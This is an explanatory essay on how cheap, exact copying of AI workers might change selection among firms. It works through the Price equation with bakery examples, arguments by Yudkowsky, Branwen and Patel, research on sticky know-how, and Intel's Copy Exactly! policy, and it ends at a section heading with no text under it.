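# How cheap, exact copying of AI workers would change selection among organizations

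## What does selection among organizations need, and how is its speed measured?

Selection among organizations occurs when some firms, branches and other working units grow or multiply while others shrink or close, so that the practices of the successful ones take up a larger share of the economy. It differs from learning inside an organization, where an existing unit changes how it works, though both happen at once in any industry. Even very good companies rarely reproduce themselves, partly because much of their know-how is held by people, who cannot be copied.

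AI systems could remove that part of the reason. An AI worker, meaning an AI system that does a job in an organization, consists of a model and its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Most of this is data, which a computer can copy exactly. In an AI-staffed organization, where AI workers do most or all of the work, including management, the owners of a successful branch could start another with copies of the same staff. Selection might then run much faster than it has among organizations of people. But it might run at nearly the old pace if it was slow mostly for other reasons, such as the months or years it takes to find out whether a business works. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what selection needs and how to measure its speed.

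### Variation, inheritance and unequal growth

Suppose a city has a hundred bakeries. Half bake once, early in the morning, and half also bake a second batch in mid-afternoon to sell warm to people on their way home. This difference is variation. The second batch brings in extra profit, so the bakeries that make it open new shops somewhat more often than the rest. This is unequal growth caused by the practice. When a twice-a-day bakery opens a new shop, the new shop also bakes twice a day, which is inheritance. As a result, the share of twice-a-day bakeries rises, even if no existing bakery changes how often it bakes.

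The share of bakeries that bake a second batch stops rising if any one of these conditions is missing. If every bakery already bakes twice, they all grow faster and no shares change. If the second batch has no effect on profit, its share changes only by luck. And if each new shop's manager decides when to bake regardless of what the parent shop did, successful bakeries open more new shops but don't pass the practice on to them.

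Closures alone can also change how common a practice is. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, borrow the geneticist George Price's distinction between subset selection, which is like picking apples from a fruit stall, and successor selection, in which the later population consists at least partly of copies. Suppose rents go up and twenty of the once-a-day bakeries close. The share of shops that bake twice a day rises from 50% to 62.5%, though no new shop has opened. But subset selection can only remove existing shops, so once the weaker ones have gone, it stops until somebody supplies new shops or new practices. Successor selection also adds copies, so it can turn one good bakery into a hundred.

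### What organizations pass on

Organisms inherit genes, and the usual view is that organizations inherit routines. A routine is a repeated way of doing things in an organization that can outlast the people who perform it. This view comes from *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982), the book that founded modern evolutionary economics. The afternoon batch is a routine, and so is the way a hospital hands patients over between shifts or the way an insurer settles small claims. In Nelson and Winter's models, a firm with good routines makes money and expands, so its routines come to govern more of the industry's output, even though the firm has no offspring in the biological sense.

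Hodgson and Knudsen define a routine as a disposition, a group's stored capacity to act in a certain way when something triggers it, rather than as the visible behaviour. For example, a firm that works only on weekdays still has its routines on Saturday, when nobody is carrying them out, and the right cues start them again on Monday morning. The cues come largely from other people. In the bakery, the assistant at the counter puts the sign out on smelling the ovens, and the baker looks at the queue that forms to decide whether to start another tray. Each person's habits help trigger the others'. When someone leaves, the replacement has to learn the habits that keep the chain going, and until then the routine may run badly or lapse.

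This makes a routine much harder to copy than a page of instructions. Hodgson and Knudsen note that the successful cases in the literature usually combined written instructions with a lot of personal example, advice and contact, and that the receiving organization had to be flexible enough to absorb what was passed on. They rate routines well below genes in how long they last and how accurately they are copied.

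There are several ways in which a routine can reach more people or more places:

- An organization expands and hires people into routines that already run.
- It opens branches. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, describe companies that create large numbers of similar outlets, the "McDonalds approach", and count such companies in over 60 industries.
- Employees leave and found a firm of their own, a spin-off, and take with them what they learned.
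- Rivals imitate what they can see, or hire away the people who know.
- Consultants carry a practice from client to client, or a government or an employers' association requires it of everybody.

Replication here means that an organization copies its own practices into new units or offshoots, with full access to the original. Imitation means that a rival copies from outside, without that access. For example, the owner of the twice-a-day bakery can see when the dough goes into the fridge, while a competitor across the street sees only the warm bread at five o'clock and has to guess how it was made.

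How much the access helps depends on how intricate the practice is. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) simulates a firm trying to reproduce its own successful strategy while a rival with poorer information tries to copy it. Both succeeded when the strategy was simple, and both found it about equally hard when the strategy was highly intricate, because small errors are enough to spoil a tightly connected design. The firm's better information gave it a clear lead only at moderate complexity. A technology that made copying more exact for the original's owner but didn't help outsiders would therefore extend that lead to more intricate strategies. If the technology helped outsiders just as much, the practice would spread faster and its inventor would gain less from it.

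### The Price equation

Price published the standard way of measuring all this in the early 1970s. In words: the change in the average of a trait, from one cycle to the next, equals the tendency of units with more of the trait to leave more successors, plus the average change in the trait between a unit and its successors. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait. For a practice that a bakery either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and the average z̄ is the share of bakeries that have it. The letter w stands for the number of successors a unit has one cycle later, counting the unit itself if it is still open, and w̄ is the average of w over all units. A shop that closed has a w of 0, one that carried on has a w of 1, and one that carried on and opened a branch has a w of 2. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of successors and trait, which equals the average of w times z minus the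 product of their averages. It is positive when units with the practice leave more successors on average than units without it. E means the average over all units, and Δz is the difference between a unit's trait and the average trait of its successors.

The first term is selection. The second is change in transmission, which covers everything that happens to the practice between a unit and its successors, including faulty copying, forgetting and deliberate improvement. The w in this second term gives more weight to units with many successors and no weight to units with none. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the example of very sick individuals who would pass on a badly distorted trait if they reproduced. They don't reproduce, so the distortion never appears in the population. The business equivalent is a failing shop that would train a new branch badly but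 never opens one.

The equation holds for any population. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) presents it as the chain rule for differences, in which a total change splits into the part due to shifting frequencies and the part due to shifting trait values. The equation only divides up a change, so it cannot predict whether afternoon baking will be profitable next year, and someone still has to observe w and Δz. It is useful for checking vague claims about competition, because anyone who claims that selection will speed up has to say which of the quantities will change and by how much.

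### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a hundred bakeries. Fifty are twice-a-day bakeries, whose practice makes them multiply by 1.2 per cycle, and the other fifty multiply by 1.0. After one cycle there are sixty twice-a-day bakeries and fifty others. If copying is perfect, the practice is now in 60 out of 110 shops, or 54.5%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.05 and the average number of successors is 1.1, and 0.05/1.1 gives the rise of 4.5 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because copying is perfect.

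Now suppose copying is poor. In each cycle, 30% of the shops that should have the practice, old and new, fail to keep or learn it. A key baker might leave, or a new branch might never get the timing right. Only 42 of the 60 shops then bake twice a day, which is 38.2% of all 110. Selection still adds 4.5 percentage points, but transmission subtracts 16.4. The practice is disappearing even though it is profitable for every shop that uses it, and an observer who looked only at individual shops' profits could not tell why.

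The break-even point is easiest to calculate while the practice is rare, because its spread then hardly affects the average. Each shop with the practice becomes 1.2 shops per cycle, so the number with the practice grows only if 1.2 times the fraction that keep it exceeds 1. This means fewer than one shop in six can lose the practice per cycle. With a bigger advantage, the practice can spread despite more loss. If 30% of shops lost it per cycle, each shop with the practice would have to become more than about 1.43 shops.

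Below the threshold, the practice spreads, but it never takes over completely as long as some units keep losing it. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes a balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission. In the bakery example, the balance point works out as follows.

| Share of units that lose the practice each cycle | Share at which the practice settles | Cycles needed to go from 1% to 50% |
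|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25 |
| 1% | 94% | 27 |
| 5% | 70% | 39 |
| 10% | 40% | never gets there |
| 17% or more | 0% | never gets there |

How much anyone gains from exact copying depends on how bad copying was before. Reducing the loss from 20% to 5% turns a practice that dies out into one that most of the industry uses, while reducing it from 1% to none gains very little.

Poor copying also changes which practice wins. Suppose a third sort of bakery uses a simpler trick that makes shops multiply by only 1.1 per cycle but that nobody ever gets wrong. If copying errors remove 10% of the afternoon batch's faithful users each cycle, their number multiplies by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the simpler trick wins. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows it for a population on a fitness landscape with one tall,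 narrow peak and one lower, broad one. When offspring differ enough from their parents, those born on the narrow peak fall off it, and the population gathers on the broad one. The paper cites experiments on viruses that support this. If organizations have long copied each other badly, some of today's common practices may be common because they are hard to get wrong.

Transmission can also raise a practice's share. If copying inside firms is again perfect, and one in ten of the once-a-day bakeries imitates the afternoon batch during a cycle, those five shops raise the share from 54.5% to 59.1%. The transmission term is now positive and equal to the selection term, at 4.5 points each. A practice can therefore spread through an industry with little or no selection among organizations, because existing firms adopt it. A rising share is poor evidence of selection unless one also knows which firms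 grew and which closed.

### From cycles to years

The equation compares one selection cycle with the next, however long a cycle lasts. A selection cycle is the time from creating or changing a unit to expanding, copying or closing it because of its results. People often confuse selection strength with selection speed. Selection strength is how much a trait changes an organization's growth, survival or offspring in one cycle (1.2 against 1.0 in the example). Selection speed is how fast the trait's share of the population changes per calendar year.

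With perfect copying, the ratio of shops with the practice to shops without it grows by a factor of 1.2 each cycle. For the practice to spread from 1% of shops to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 50 cycles. If a cycle lasts five years, because it takes that long to open a branch and see whether it is profitable, 50 cycles take about 250 years. With one-month cycles, selection of the same strength is sixty times faster and takes about four years.

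The number of cycles also depends on the strength of selection. A practice that multiplies its users by 1.1 each cycle, relative to non-users, needs 96 cycles to go from 1% to 99%, while one that doubles them needs 13. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which denies that corporations evolve in any strong sense, says a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. At five years per generation, that would be almost 4,000 years, longer than any company has existed. He adds that such a gene, starting from one individual, has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all, because a small advantage seldom outlasts early bad luck. A single bakery with a slightly better habit is in much the same position, since its owner could fall ill before the habit spreads.

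The comparison between 250 years and four assumes that the practice gives as large an advantage in a month as it used to give in five years. This is false for the afternoon batch, which brings in some extra profit each day. An advantage that compounds to a factor of 1.2 over five years compounds to a factor of only 1.003 over a month. If the owners start to review their shops monthly and nothing else changes, the practice needs about 3,000 monthly cycles, which again takes 250 years. For the four-year figure to hold, bakeries with the practice would have to multiply by 1.2 relative to the others every month, which is almost ninefold in a year.

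Shorter cycles therefore speed up selection only where the length of the cycle limited growth. A bakery owner may have the profits and customers for five new shops but need years to find and train the people for one. Opening shops faster would let her business spread faster. It would not help an owner whose growth is limited by how many people in the city want warm bread at five o'clock.

### Fidelity, variation and cycle length

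AI staff might change three of the quantities in this arithmetic, and the effects need not point the same way.

Replication fidelity is how closely a copied worker, routine or organization matches the original in the traits that affect its success. It affects selection through the transmission term, and it could matter a great deal because a practice lost in copying more often than the threshold of one in six disappears, however good it is. Good traits can persist even if only some of the copying is exact. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, people decide how much computing power each line gets, and average fitness may fall over time, even to zero. But he proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself, the population ends up at the highest fitness it can reach, because the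 exact copies preserve gains that altered successors might lose. His model leaves out communication among the systems and any adaptation to what others do. It also concerns programs rather than firms, and copying a firm's staff exactly does not copy its premises, contracts or customers.

Variation, the differences among organizations on which selection can act, enters through the covariance. In the example the covariance equals 0.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share with the practice. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing, so a practice held by 1% of units gains only 0.2 points in its first cycle. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection gives the effect on growth: with perfect copying, average fitness rises each cycle by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. In the bakery example this is 0.01/1.1, which raises the average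 multiplication factor from 1.100 to 1.109. With no variance there is no rise, whatever the fidelity. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a Price equation for organizations that employ both people and AI agents, with one term for selection between groups and others for selection among the people and among the AI agents inside each group. An industry could have great variety inside every firm but hardly any between firms, and selection between firms would then have little effect.

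How many years selection takes also depends on the length of each cycle. A cycle includes at least two delays, since a unit takes time to build and then more time to show whether it works. Suppose, again only for illustration, that building a branch takes one of the five years and finding out whether it works takes the other four. AI workers who could staff a new branch on the day it opened would remove at most that one year from each cycle, which would cut the total from 250 years to 200.

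## Why have successful companies not copied themselves across the economy?

Human staff are only one possible obstacle. Successful companies may also have stopped spreading because they ran out of customers, or because nobody knew what had made them successful.

### The case that people were the obstacle

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He asks what selection needs in order to build up complex features over many rounds, and he lists six conditions:

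- There are things that replicate.
- Their characteristics vary substantially.
- Some of them reproduce substantially more than others.
- The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction.
- Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately enough for them to last many generations.
- Births are frequent, so that newcomers make up a significant part of the breeding population.

All six conditions have to hold through many rounds. Companies vary, compete and occasionally found offshoots, but Yudkowsky thinks the offshoots inherit far too little. Much of a company's character comes from its key officers, who cannot be copied, so a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If a company's descendants four generations later hardly resemble it, selection can build on at most about four generations of results, because the effects of anything earlier have been lost.

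If each new company keeps half of what made its parent unusual, 6% of the original difference is left after four generations. If each keeps 90%, 66% is left. DNA has only about one copying error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene of a thousand bases has an even chance of passing unchanged through roughly 69,000 generations.

Yudkowsky concludes that the complex features of companies come mainly from human intelligence. Specifying such a feature takes hundreds of bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking the best of a thousand companies supplies only about ten bits, so the market adds just a little information by removing some of the designs people create.

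Exact copying would make inheritance reliable, but it would not fix the shortage of generations. Yudkowsky says that even if companies had always copied themselves with digital accuracy, they would be at most ten generations into their evolution. But his conditions are for building complex features by selection alone, and spreading a feature that somebody has already designed takes much less selection. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that if a single self-replicating robot lost the circuit that stops it replicating, its descendants could overrun everything after one step of selection. Similarly, if owners could copy a well-designed company a thousand times, the copies might change an industry in one round of selection.

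In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asks why today's businesses are not all descendants of one extremely efficient company of fifty years ago. He answers that companies vary and undergo selection but do not replicate. Anyone with the program AlphaZero, which plays board games, can copy it indefinitely, and every copy plays as well as the original. But a large company's new division may lack whatever made the parent good, and a business it buys keeps its old character. A company may even fail to reproduce itself over time, as it grows sluggish and its managers struggle to preserve its culture. Branwen adds that, new technology aside, the average company seems little more efficient than the average company of fifty years ago. That comparison is hard to test, since much of what companies have learned since then is how to use new technology.

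Some evidence suggests that good results depend on particular people as well as on company policy. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2023) studied two large retail companies in which managers moved between stores while company practices stayed largely fixed. The managers accounted for a large share of the differences in productivity between stores. Even with the same practices in every store, a retailer cannot have its best manager run them all.

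In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies Branwen's argument to companies staffed entirely by AI. Their owners could copy the best engineers together with their tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. They could also copy a small team that had worked well and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once. Patel was only 25% sure that his essay roughly described how such companies would work.

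### Growth, imitation and design

Selection can work without any company having offspring, as in Nelson and Winter's models. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only people still travelling are on that road, though none of them planned well or changed course. Similarly, companies whose habits happen to suit the conditions grow relative to the rest and become the usual type. The absence of cloned companies is therefore weak evidence against selection.

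Growth also requires copying, because new staff must learn the company's practices. Suppose a company of 100 people grows by 20% a year, and 15% of its staff leave each year. After three years it employs 173 people, of whom about 61 were there at the start, so nearly two-thirds of the staff have had to learn its practices in that time. If they learn badly, the company loses the practices that made it grow. Human staff can therefore slow selection through growth for the same reason that they make spin-offs unlike their parents.

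Imitation, which Alchian calls the economic counterpart of heredity, is a more serious difficulty for Branwen's puzzle. Companies copy whatever visibly successful companies have in common, such as a conventional markup on costs. If they copy quickly, the company that invented a good practice loses its lead before it can take over, and no giant company descends from it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it is business plans that evolve, and that they can pass between companies without any company reproducing. Another doubted that people copy business plans accurately, because the same idea means different things to different people.

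The doubt seems right for intricate practices. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *What Do Managers Do*, note that people have written more than 300 books and thousands of articles about Toyota. Yet until quite recently, many other car companies had great difficulty imitating its practices. Imitation by rivals can thus explain why a company that invents a good pricing rule doesn't take over its industry, but it explains much less about companies whose advantage lies in how hundreds of people work together.

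The economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's biological analogy in 1952 because it left out deliberate human decisions. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* recounts the dispute and adds that late in life she told Hodgson she had revised her opinion. Her objection still matters here because a manager who sees one shop do well can order the others to adopt its layout next week, or can design a better one, without waiting for any shop to close. AI managers might do both faster than people, so companies could improve quickly with little selection among them.

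Deliberate copying can fail even with full access to the original. Gibbons and Henderson describe a study of 41 units of one American food company that used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for very similar customers. After the researchers adjusted for local conditions, equipment age and several other differences, the best unit was still twice as productive as the worst, even though the company's managers could have visited the best unit whenever they liked.

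Limited demand can also stop a good company from spreading. A ferry company that serves the only island in the area has nowhere to send a second crew, even one as good as the first. If there are other islands, local conditions may make its methods fail there, or regulation may keep it out because another company holds the licence. A company with market power may earn more by selling less at a higher price. Branwen himself says that large successful corporations coast on inertia, monopoly or regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to oversee. This part of his account does not depend on whether anyone can copy staff.

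Weak competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gibbons and Henderson report a study by Bloom and Van Reenen in which companies with many competitors had better management practices than companies with few, by 0.14 points on a standardized score. This is a correlation, so competition may not be the cause. But Gibbons and Henderson also find that large differences in productivity persist even in very competitive industries, where badly run companies have little protection.

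### Four kinds of friction

The obstacles fall into four groups: people cannot transfer the know-how, will not transfer it, cannot tell what caused the success, or would gain nothing from copying it. Gibbons and Henderson instead group the obstacles by where a manager gets stuck: the manager may not know that the company is behind, not know what to do about it, have no incentive to act, or try hard and still fail to change the organization. Their third category includes both owners with no market to expand into and employees who would lose money by changing. These two cases need separating because AI staff might change the employees' incentives but not the owners'.

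**People cannot transfer the know-how.** Studies of failed transfers inside companies suggest that this is common. AI staff would help most here, because a copied AI worker keeps whatever the original had in its model and memory. Some know-how, though, lies in the relations between people. Gibbons and Henderson emphasize relational contracts, which are shared understandings too dependent on circumstances for a court to enforce. The drug company Merck, for example, wanted its scientists to behave almost like academics and still help to find drugs, but nobody could write down in advance how many papers a scientist should publish. In some of the models they review, two initially identical companies reach different levels of cooperation through luck. If an AI team happened to cooperate well, its owner could copy it with the understandings among its members in place. Suppliers and customers, however,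 would have had no dealings with the new team and might not trust it.

The scarcest know-how might also remain with a person. In an August 2024 interview with Patel (*Dwarkesh Patel Interview*), Branwen expected AI staff to be too short-sighted for novel long-term strategy. He therefore expected companies with a human chief executive who chose among the AI staff's proposals to outcompete companies run entirely by AI. If he is right, copying such a company's AI staff would leave out its most valuable member, the chief executive.

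**People will not transfer the know-how.** Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*) invented a way to cut material for footballs with less waste and gave it to randomly chosen producers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all of them stood to gain, but few had adopted it after 15 months. The researchers suspected the cutters were the obstacle. Most firms paid them by the piece, so they gained nothing from reducing waste, and the new method slowed them down at first. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings if they showed the owner they could use the method, and adoption rose significantly.

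An AI worker without piece-rate pay would have no such reason to resist. Patel goes further and expects conflicts of interest between a company and its employees to disappear, which assumes that the AI workers want what the company wants. He also expects a worse conflict between AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. He points out that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or clone workers with equivalent skills, and still lack Tesla's driving data. An owner who keeps such data secret prevents outsiders from copying the company, even if its staff are easy to duplicate.

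**People cannot tell what caused the success.** Sometimes the cause is luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. If heirs take over the game, a dozen or so pairs are still playing after a thousand years. In each of those pairs, one family has been ahead the whole time without any skill. A company's long run of profits might also be luck, in which case its owners would gain nothing by copying its methods.

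If a company succeeds because of its staff, exact copying removes the need to identify what makes them successful. In the interview, Branwen suggests copying whole departments as packages, such as a programmer, a manager, a secretary and specialists in finance and law. Some groups work well together though nobody can say why. The owner could copy such a group whole, try small changes in some copies and keep the version that did best. Copying would not help if the original department did well because of its location, or because a competitor happened to go bankrupt that year.

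**People would gain nothing from copying the company.** AI staff would mostly leave this obstacle in place, since a ferry company with only one island to serve would still have no use for a copy of itself. The exception is where AI staff lower costs enough to make a new market worth serving. An island with too few passengers to cover the wages of a human office staff might support a ferry if AI workers did the bookings and accounts for much less. But lower costs can enlarge the market in this way for every company that can use AI staff, good or bad.

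| Friction | Likely effect of AI staff | What would stay |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot transfer the know-how | Remove much of it | Know-how held by human leaders; trust of customers and suppliers |
| People will not transfer it | Reduce | Conflicts between owners and managers; secrecy towards rivals |
| People cannot tell what caused the success | Reduce | Luck and local circumstances |
| People would gain nothing from copying it | Mostly leave | Limited demand, regulation, market power |

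### How to tell the explanations apart

In some industries copying is already cheap because the know-how is recorded in software or simple written procedures. If selection has been slow mainly because know-how is hard to transfer, the best companies in those industries should gain market share faster than the best companies elsewhere. Their new units should soon perform like the original, and weak competitors should lose customers or close sooner. If selection has been slow mainly because demand is limited, cheap copying should make new units cheaper to open, but market shares should still change at roughly the same pace as before.

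If a method fails to spread because people are unwilling to transfer it, paying them should help. The second experiment in Pakistan tested this with a bonus that changed workers' incentives to use the method without changing the method itself. Adoption rose, so inability to learn the method cannot have been the only obstacle at those firms.

If a shop succeeded partly through luck, even exact copies of it will tend to be less profitable. Suppose that half of the variation in shops' profits comes from lasting differences in staff and practices, and the other half from location and luck. If a shop's profits are 40% above average, exact copies of it elsewhere should on average have profits about 20% above. Better copying couldn't close this gap, though owners might blame it on faulty copying. If the copies' profits were only 5% above average, and rose towards 20% as copying improved, the difficulty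 of transferring know-how would account for the gap between 5% and 20%.

Comparisons between industries can mislead, because cheap copying is rarely the only difference. A software company can often serve another customer at almost no extra cost, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Either advantage could let a company take over its industry even if its internal practices were hard to copy. A cleaner test would follow a single company that builds one practice into software while its other practices still depend on what employees know. The company's customers, owners and regulators stay the same, so if that practice then reaches new branches much faster than the rest, cheaper copying is the likely reason. Whether the company also gains on its rivals depends on how soon they get the same software.

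## Why is know-how hard to copy between groups of people?

When a company cannot put a practice into software, one group of people has to learn it from another. This can be difficult even inside one company, as it was for the food company whose best unit was twice as productive as its worst. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) writes that he often found twofold gaps between otherwise comparable units of a company, and sometimes tenfold gaps.

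### Know-how that people cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where one of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and riding along the curve brings the bicycle upright. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve has to vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Most cyclists follow this rule without knowing it. A beginner who memorized it from a manual would still fall over, because nobody can calculate the right curve while falling.

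Nelson and Winter extended this idea from personal skills to the routines of organizations. People carry out a routine without being able to describe every step, and an organization retains it mainly by using it. The knowledge is also spread over several people, so no one employee could write it all down. When nurses hand over patients between shifts, for example, the form lists each patient's drugs and test results. But an experienced nurse may also know that one colleague says "a bit restless" only when she is seriously worried. Neither nurse may ever have noticed that they had this knowledge, and it is lost if either of them moves to another ward.

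Franchise companies depend heavily on manuals. In *Putting strategy into action*, Friesl, Larty and Jacobs studied one with 56 outlets in Britain, Ireland and continental Europe. Its headquarters gave franchisees sales manuals, letter templates, case studies and a list of ten steps to sales success. Interviews with 20 franchisees showed that this material sometimes helped them focus and coordinate their work. In other cases their work diverged from the material, which made it harder to keep the outlets alike.

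Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, found that manufacturing capabilities moved to new sites faster when they were more codifiable and more teachable. Codifiability is how far people can put know-how into documents or software, and teachability is how easily new workers can learn it. Know-how can have one without the other. Most people can teach a child to ride a bicycle without writing anything down, while a chemical recipe with thousands of settings fits into a file but may take an operator years to understand. The processes that companies manage to codify may be simpler to begin with, so writing down a difficult process might not make it move as fast as a simple one.

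How soon rivals imitated a capability depended instead on how common the relevant know-how already was among competitors, and on whether the original company kept improving its product or process. A company can therefore write down its know-how to speed up its own expansion without necessarily helping its rivals much. But Zander and Kogut also suggest that because codifying knowledge is valuable, companies adopt ways of organizing that don't suit every competitive environment. This resembles the simple baking trick that spreads because nobody gets it wrong, even though a harder practice would earn more.

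Researchers have described knowledge as both "sticky" inside companies and "leaky" between them, and *Knowledge and Organization* tries to reconcile these descriptions. Knowledge probably moves this way partly because people learn most easily from others who already know similar things. An engineer may quickly understand what an engineer at a rival company has done, but struggle to explain it to her own sales department.

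### What makes transfers difficult inside a company

Stickiness is the difficulty and cost of moving a practice from one part of an organization to another. Managers usually blame it on motivation. They say that divisions are jealous of each other, that people with the know-how gain nothing by sharing it, and that the people who need it dislike ideas from outside. Szulanski tested this view with a survey of 122 transfers of 38 practices in eight companies, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente. He excluded any practice that one person could carry out alone. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the receiving unit and a third party who had observed the transfer. He got back 271 questionnaires, or 61%.

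To measure stickiness he looked for trouble, on the grounds that an easy transfer is one that nobody has much to say about. One scale covered missed deadlines, overspending and disappointment with the result. Four others covered the problems that arose at successive stages:

- before the company decided on the transfer
- between that decision and the first day of use
- while the new unit worked up to satisfactory results
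- while the practice became routine there

He then measured nine possible causes and used canonical correlation, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of causes that best matches a weighted combination of difficulties. The two combinations had a correlation of 0.87, so they shared about 75% of their variance. A larger weight means the cause contributed more to the match.

| Possible cause of stickiness | Weight |
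|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organization is a poor setting for transfers | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient doubts the source's reliability | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks the capacity to retain practices | −0.25 |

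Absorptive capacity is the ability to see the value of new knowledge, take it in and use it, and it depends largely on what people already know. Causal ambiguity means that people cannot say exactly why a practice works or fails. In an arduous relationship, the two units are distant and communicate with effort. Low absorptive capacity, causal ambiguity and arduous relationships outweighed both kinds of missing motivation, and Szulanski concluded that companies often fail to spread good practices because they don't know how, rather than because they don't want to.

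The negative weight at the bottom of the table surprised him. It implies that units that were worse at making practices stick had less trouble. He suggests that the units best at keeping routines first had to unlearn their old ones, and he surveyed units only four to eight months after they began using the new practice.

The table's ranking may not hold generally. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were already trying to do so. If most people in the sample were fairly willing, differences in willingness could not explain much. In Sialkot, where the cutters stood to lose money by adopting the new method, paying them raised adoption. Szulanski also notes that the survey missed most aborted transfers, where open resistance may have been common.

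Some of the questionnaire's questions about difficulty overlap with its questions about causes. One is whether the recipient knew what questions to ask the source, which is close to measuring absorptive capacity. Another is whether the source could easily explain its superior results, which is close to measuring causal ambiguity. This overlap probably inflates the correlation of 0.87. It does not obviously favour know-how over motivation, though, since another difficulty question is whether the source was reluctant to share crucial knowledge. Missing answers also left only 87 of the 271 questionnaires for the main analysis. When Szulanski dropped the scale with the most gaps, he could use 142, and the same three causes had the largest weights, in the same order, but the smaller weights were less stable.

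### Copying before understanding

A company that waited until it understood exactly why its best unit did well might never open another. Winter and Szulanski's *Replication as Strategy* describes how chains get around this problem. In their account, every successful business model has an Arrow core, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, describes it as the full and correct specification of which features are worth replicating and where they would work best. Nobody knows the Arrow core at the start. For example, the founder of a bakery chain has one good shop with hundreds of features, including the recipe, the oven, the street, the opening hours and the way the owner greets people, and some contribute nothing.

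Replication therefore begins with exploration, in which the company tries out versions of the business, refines them and forms a view of what matters. Then it settles on one version and copies it on a large scale. It uses a working shop as a template, so that staff at a new shop can check things no one thought to put in the manual, such as how high to stack the trays or who unlocks the back door. They copy the template closely, including features that seem pointless, and adapt only once the new shop performs as well as the original.

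This order also makes faults easier to find. If a disappointing new shop differs from the template in two ways, those differences offer three possible explanations: the first, the second or both together. Ten differences offer 1,023, so a manager who tried to improve ten things before opening may never find out which of them caused the problem.

The chip maker Intel adopted an unusually strict form of this approach, called "Copy Exactly!". Output quality at its factories used to drop predictably whenever they took over a new technology from the development plant. Staff named this drop the "Intel U", after the shape of the curve (Chao and Splinter, *Intel Technology Journal Q4, 1998*). In one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the development plant's yield, the share of chips that work. Engineers had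 treated each transfer as a chance to improve the equipment and the recipe.

They did not welcome the new policy. In a talk at Stanford, STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), the Intel executive who imposed it recalls that someone at the meeting asked whether they could vote on it. He agreed, but having counted 21 people in the room, he told them that he had 22 votes. From then on, factories copied the development plant's equipment, suppliers and plumbing, down to the diameter of a pipe and the number of bends in it. Such small details could matter, since the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect on production. According to China Daily (2006), engineers even tried to match the colour of workers' gloves.

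The engineers compared each new factory with the original at four levels: what went into each machine, what came out of each step, how small test structures performed and how the finished chips performed. If the results at one level did not match, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to adjust some other setting until the results matched, because that might affect something nobody was measuring. Once, the tiny metal lines on the chips were faulty. Because the factory was otherwise a copy, the engineers had only a few exceptions and possible copying errors to check, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. They estimated that finding it would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

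Copy Exactly! still left room for change. Factories in Europe had to adapt to a different electricity supply, and engineers could propose improvements, provided that every site introduced them at the same time. Intel also kept the policy out of technology development, where it wanted new ideas. Under the policy, new factories began to match the original's yield from the first test wafers. This is Intel's own before-and-after comparison, with no control group of factories using the old method. Intel also introduced audits and joint engineering teams along with the copying, so copying may not explain all of the improvement. But the week-long search for the typing error shows directly how exact copying can help.

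Even Intel could not transfer everything through equipment and documents. Copied machines were of little use without people who had worked alongside those who already knew how to run them. China Daily reported that employees from around the world spent more than a year at the Oregon development lab, where each learned a small part of the new recipe to take back to their home factory.

### Do outlets that copy more closely survive longer?

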